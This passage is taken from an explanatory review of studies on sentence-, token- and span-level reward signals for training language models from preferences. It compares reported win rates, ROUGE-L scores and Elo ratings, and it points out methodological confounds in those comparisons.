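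The opposite combination, in which an ordinary reward model scored the segments, lowered the win rate to 14.39%, below that of the starting model, and shortened the average answer to 691 characters. Evidently, a reward model that has only learned to score complete answers can be poor at scoring incomplete ones.

### Reward models for sentences

The same failure appears in Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. They define a sentence's reward as the change in the reward model's score when the sentence is added:

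reward for sentence i = r(text up to the end of sentence i) − r(text up to its start).

If every sentence had the same fixed weight, these rewards would form a telescoping sum equal to the score for the whole answer minus the score for the prompt alone. The prompt's score cancels in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so training would be the same as for an ordinary reward model. Qiu and colleagues therefore let the reward model learn a different weight for each sentence.

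Their reward model was on average 2.7% more accurate than a whole-answer reward model at picking the better of two answers on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. They then used it to train a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the result with models trained in other ways. A win rate above 50% favours sentence rewards:

| Sentence rewards compared with | Win rate | Win rate, corrected for length |
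|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer reward model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence reward model, one reward per answer | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Whole-answer reward model, scoring sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |

The comparison in the first row changes both the reward model and how the reward is delivered, and most of the advantage disappears after correcting for length. A result of 51.4% on 805 prompts could easily be chance. After the same kind of correction, Yin and colleagues found that sentence rewards scored 1.5 points below whole-answer rewards. The two studies don't really conflict, because neither shows a clear difference in quality between sentence and whole-answer rewards after correcting for length.

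The third row is a better test of how rewards are delivered, because both conditions use the same reward model. Sentence-by-sentence rewards again performed better, though only by a small margin after the correction.

The success of sentence scoring also depended on how the scores were computed. Qiu and colleagues tried a simpler version that averaged the scores at the end of each sentence, without subtracting the score at the sentence's start. It won 40.1% of comparisons with their full method, fewer than the 44.0% won by a whole-answer reward model.

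Despite the paper's title, this reward model learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI judge, not people, rates whole answers. The experiment therefore can't show how well people's judgements of sentences would work.

### Splitting one score among sentences and tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary reward model fixed and changes only how its score is divided among tokens. The method first replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the score changes, and converts these changes into sentence shares that add up to the original score. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

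They compared this with two simpler versions. One divides the score among sentences and spreads each sentence's share evenly over its tokens. The other weights the tokens but gives every sentence the same share. The reward model and its labels stay the same, so this comparison is closer to varying only the unit. But the sentence shares come from replacing sentences, while the token shares come from a network that learns during training, so the method of assigning credit changes along with the unit.

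With aggressive settings, such as a high learning rate, the token version was more prone to instability early in training than the sentence version. Later, the full method reached the highest rewards, followed by the token version, the sentence version, and ordinary training with a single score.

Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini and a separate reward model compare the answers. These are the full method's wins and losses, with ties making up the rest:

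| Full method compared with | GPT-4o mini | Reward model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the answer | 53.0% won, 36.5% lost | 51.1% won, 39.5% lost |
| Sentences only | 54.5% won, 35.4% lost | 49.5% won, 44.6% lost |
| Tokens only | 48.6% won, 41.6% lost | 52.2% won, 43.5% lost |

The full method won every comparison, but results for the simpler versions differed between the two judges. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the sentence version did no better against the full method than ordinary training did. With the other judge, the sentence version came closest to the full method. That judge is a larger relative of the reward model used in training, so it may share some of that model's biases. The results support combining sentences and tokens more than choosing one over the other. No people judged the sentences, the tokens or the final answers.

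### When a model marks the spans

*Text2Grad* trains on judgements of parts of an answer, but in its main experiments those judgements come from GPT-4o rather than people. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4o wrote a critique and picked out at most two good phrases and two poor ones. A reward model learned to imitate the critiques and phrase choices. During the language model's training, each token in a good phrase earned +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and every other token 0.

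The researchers compared this with labelling the tokens individually. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's word sequence matches a summary written by a person:

| Training method | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Imitating example summaries only | 0.195 |
| Token labels | 0.196 |
| One score for the summary | 0.262 |
| Marked spans, without a critique first | 0.275 |
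| Marked spans, after a critique | 0.291 |

Token labels barely improved this score. They covered about 70% of the tokens, while the marked spans covered about 30%, so the comparison changed both the unit and the amount of labelling. *Text2Grad* attributes the poor result partly to labels on function words, such as "the" and "of", which have little to do with a summary's quality. Token labels limited to the few words that matter might do much better, but someone would have to choose those words, which is most of the work of marking spans.

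Whether spans helped also depended on the quality of the marks. On programming tests, the model trained with marks made after a critique solved 66.1% of problems on average, compared with 62.5% for the model trained with a single score per answer and 59.2% for the model trained with marks made without a critique. Win rates on AlpacaEval followed the same order, at 34.7%, 32.4% and 28.6%. A single score can therefore work better than span rewards when the spans are poorly chosen.

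### Rewriting what people disliked

CH-Wang and colleagues collected both people's highlights and their choices between answers, so they could compare training on each. To use the highlights, they had the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, correct the disliked passages one at a time from left to right. Each two consecutive versions formed a training pair, with the later version as the winner.

For example, if an annotator disliked "Lyon" and the sentence about repainting, the first rewrite would correct the city, and the second would also fix or remove that sentence. Each pair of consecutive versions would differ in only one place, like the Lyon and Paris answers whose shared words cancelled out in training.

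The method doesn't require annotators to agree on where a highlight starts and ends, which they rarely did in this study. Each series of rewrites follows one annotator's highlights, and the model may edit beyond them. If someone marks only an imprecise word, the model can rewrite the clause around it. A program checks that each step makes a single local change and has the model redo any series that fails.

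This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an AI judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The table gives Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time:

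| Training data | Pairs | Elo, people | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Final rewrites, as examples to imitate | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Step-by-step rewrites, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Step-by-step rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

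Based on the human judges' ratings, training on all the rewrites beat training on choices between answers by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the size of the lead is very uncertain from the human comparisons alone. Based on the AI judge's ratings, the lead was 253 points, with an interval from 207 to 291.

The models differed in more than the feedback unit. Those trained on rewrite pairs started from the version that had already learned to imitate the final rewrites, while the model trained on choices started from the original. This probably gave the rewrite models only a small advantage, since imitation alone hardly changed the ratings. The training formulas also differed, because the researchers used whichever worked best for each kind of data. The choice of formula mattered because training on the step-by-step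 pairs could collapse with DPO, a common formula.

The size of the edits in each pair had little effect. Each step-by-step pair changes one disliked passage, while each original-and-final pair changes all of them at once, using the same highlights. With 277 pairs of each kind, the step-by-step pairs were 8 points ahead when people judged the results and 15 points behind when the AI judge did. The advantage over choosing between answers therefore seems to come mainly from having the model correct its faults, and learning each correction separately seems to add little.

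CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that highlighting yields training pairs more than nine times as fast as choosing between answers, but they caution against simply counting pairs. Their results support this caution. Using all 1,303 step-by-step pairs instead of 277 added only 14 points in the human ratings, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment also had no group in which Llama revised its answers without seeing the highlights. Llama had the source document for every rewrite, so a second attempt might have improved some answers anyway. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain came from people marking the right passages and how much came from the second attempt.
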